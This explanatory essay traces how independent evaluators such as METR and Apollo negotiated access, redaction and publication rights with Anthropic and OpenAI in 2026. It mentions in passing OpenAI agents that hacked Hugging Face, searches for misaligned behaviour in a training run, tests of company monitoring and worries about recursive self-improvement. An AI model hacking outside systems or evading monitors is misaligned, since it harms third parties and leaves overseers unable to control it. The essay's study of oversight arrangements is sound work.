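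More troubling, OpenAI gave feedback beyond redactions, after which the investigators edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". METR had said in its notes on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's review led to no changes in tone. The edits may have made the report fairer, but a change of emphasis can greatly benefit a company, and readers have no earlier version to compare. The investigators also wrote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected their drafting and redaction decisions. Like METR in May, they stood by their substantive conclusions.

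OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the permitted period as 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the period began on 26 June, though almost all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. Earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat were out of scope. These limits may have mattered more than the redactions, because a redaction statement covers only what a company removes from a report, not what it stops investigators from examining.

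Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* objected to both kinds of control. One said the team was too small and its remit too narrow. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their first two days proved insufficient, for a total of six days on site. A third praised the investigators' work but argued that nobody should call the report independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. This commenter blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes. If companies would not agree to this, the commenter wanted a law to require it after serious incidents.

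The commenter's phrase "in any sense" goes too far. The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They reached their own conclusions from more than a thousand unredacted records and did not vouch for OpenAI's separate report, which they had not seen before publication. But the commenter was right that they depended on OpenAI's goodwill for the records, for permission to publish what they found in them, and for any invitation to investigate the next incident.

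## Publication without a company veto, and a heavily redacted report, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, less than three weeks after the Hugging Face investigation came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment, with evaluators who would work inside the company and have much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge the same day.

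SE Gyges objected that METR has close social ties to Anthropic, too few staff, and only powers that Anthropic can revoke. Publication terms could do little about the ties or the staffing. The last objection applies to every arrangement METR has had with a company, since all of them have been voluntary. Better terms could still discourage a company from withdrawing access, if METR were free to tell the public what it had lost.

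Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She argued that it was too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. She thought outsiders first needed far more evidence about how likely people are to lose control of AI and what companies do to prevent it. She wanted evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can, so that other scientists would not have to trust METR's judgment on hard scientific questions, though they would still have to trust that it was not lying.

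If an evaluator shares only its verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated rigorously or went easy on the company. Showing its evidence lets it respond to that suspicion. Cotra also wanted companies to learn from each other's safety work, which they do mainly through public documents because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally hard. She accepted that evaluators would have to redact some intellectual property. Six weeks later, Anthropic redacted much of a METR report because competitors might learn from it.

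### The terms of October 2026

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, and Anthropic announced the new arrangement the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic had given six METR staff employee-like access and compared their role to that of examiners stationed inside a bank. Anthropic could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. METR's terms allowed it to disclose whether the company had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

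In May, when Anthropic could still veto METR's work, METR had asked for a review limited to redactions. As late as June, OpenAI had a legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement also made it harder for Anthropic to end the arrangement quietly, which METR's spring pilot would have allowed. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates how secure METR's position is, because a bank cannot remove its examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

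Anthropic presented its redaction right as narrow, but METR wrote in November that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so by METR's description the right covered nearly all the evidence. Both descriptions could be accurate if Anthropic meant to use a broad right sparingly. Readers would then depend on Anthropic's restraint, much as they had depended on OpenAI's informal understanding with METR.

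Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Protecting sensitive information and sharing evidence were bound to conflict in an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, since much of the evidence would be about computing power and training.

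### Two reviews of one risk report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was written under an agreement that predated the announcement. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review, though it made minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic's feedback. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. They had used only Anthropic's internal risk report and expected different terms to govern future engagements.

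On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the new terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but it could not stop METR from disclosing that there were redactions. METR stated that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. It had also read the private version of the risk report and a large amount of other internal data, so it could compare what Anthropic told the public with what Anthropic had written privately.

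In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

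Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best guess, but someone who read only that sentence could easily have thought the company was well short of two. The private version left real doubt about whether it was above or below that. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) as a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

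The figure of 1.97 came from a private document, so Anthropic could have redacted it. METR could then have disclosed that its finding depended on something Anthropic had removed, but readers would not have known whether the missing number was 1.97 or 3. Under the earlier veto, Anthropic could have blocked even that disclosure. In fact, Anthropic let METR publish a comparison that made Anthropic's own public statement look less than candid, which is evidence that it did not use its redaction right simply to avoid embarrassment.

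### The assessment of 5 November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as the second review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, who were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They started a month before Amodei's pledge. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, the computing power used in training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse this data.

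Brinsa writes that METR got more access from Anthropic than it had expected, including test scores for unreleased models and the dates on which models became available to most employees. Those dates let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as released ones. Anthropic was free to turn down particular requests. METR never used the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to, so its findings rest on documents, data and what employees told it.

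METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR could share these top-level conclusions freely, but it wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what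 Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Anthropic redacted nothing in October, when it had a veto, and most of the best evidence in November, when it had only a right to redact. METR had used only a risk report for the October review, whereas in November it drew on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. An evaluator with more access learns more that a company wants to keep secret, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to how free the evaluator was.

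METR disclosed more about these redactions than about those in the Frontier Risk Report, where it did not mark where companies had removed supporting examples. This time, METR said that its table and notes in the text covered all of Anthropic's redactions that were important to the conclusions. Readers could therefore see which kinds of evidence were missing, but not how strongly that evidence supported METR's view.

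### What readers could still check

The main evidence that remained public was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. In METR's main analysis, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficult the test tasks were, the figure ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling), and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR also relied on evidence it could not show to reach its estimate of "around twice".

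Readers could check even less of the case for AI's share of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, wrote that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI was now the main cause. Tadepalli (2026) put AI's share below half in a LessWrong post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argued that if AI had made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this computing power accounts for part of the acceleration. He modelled progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. In that model, doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast.

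METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute researchers use to test ideas. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell whether METR saw figures that answer his argument or overlooked it.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one of METR's central conclusions was that it had observed no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This may be the assessment's most alarming conclusion, and details about bottlenecks were among the things METR could not describe.

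Cotra had hoped that outside scientists would need to trust METR's honesty but not its judgment. In this case they had to trust both, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Brinsa reports that the METR team was not unanimous about the main conclusion. Readers who accept every fact METR reported still cannot tell which members were right.

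Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still serious. The safety practices Cotra wanted companies to share would do good if competitors copied them, but a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do what worries METR. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made this argument in a post that Brinsa cites, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The details are also valuable trade secrets that Anthropic would have wanted to hide whether or not it cared about safety, and outsiders cannot tell which passages it needed to remove on safety grounds.

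In its reviews of October 2025 and March 2026, METR had assessed and accepted the cuts in Anthropic's own reports. In November it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR also warned that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, so readers should not assume that it approved of the cuts it did not criticise.

METR disclosed two other facts that bear on Gyges's objection. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and declined an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. The job offer shows how close the two organisations are, and the cancelled check shows that Anthropic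 could withdraw part of METR's access after the work had begun. METR's right to disclose let the public learn of the cancellation but did not restore the check.

### The House of Commons asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not share the full report or the omitted parts, because the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

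White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, which is useful evidence because Anthropic has seen everything METR saw. But agreeing may have done the company little harm. On the day METR's assessment came out, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors might well welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast.

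Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish commercially sensitive material, but said it could still show the material privately to a parliamentary committee. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne had found the gap in White's letter, which explains why Anthropic would not want competitors to read the evidence but not why a committee could not read it in confidence. White could have argued that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians do not work under anything like METR's codenames and six levels of secrecy, but did not. Under its new terms, METR could tell Parliament that important evidence existed and roughly what kind it was, but the committee still had to ask Anthropic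 for the evidence itself.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. For METR, this is a clear improvement on June, when OpenAI had the legal right to block publication.

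The agreements put more limits on what assessors could see. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access agreed with OpenAI. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish.

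Apollo Research spelled out its publication rights in more detail. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who worked at OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

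Apollo's rule on conversations with employees is stricter. If an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitor was down for a week, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or careless remark, but it could also keep a true and important remark unpublished if OpenAI would not confirm it and no record of the fact existed.

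Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors but wrote that they did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a commitment under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which he took as a sign that the company was backing away from it. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

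This criticism is fair, but it is mainly about access. On paper, OpenAI's publication terms resemble Anthropic's, except that OpenAI can also request delays. Writing about METR's assessment of Anthropic, Brinsa argues that the time between an internal advance and its disclosure matters more once models help to build their successors, because outsiders could still intervene during that time. If METR agreed to delay a report on a training run by three months, OpenAI might be training the next model by the time anyone read the findings.
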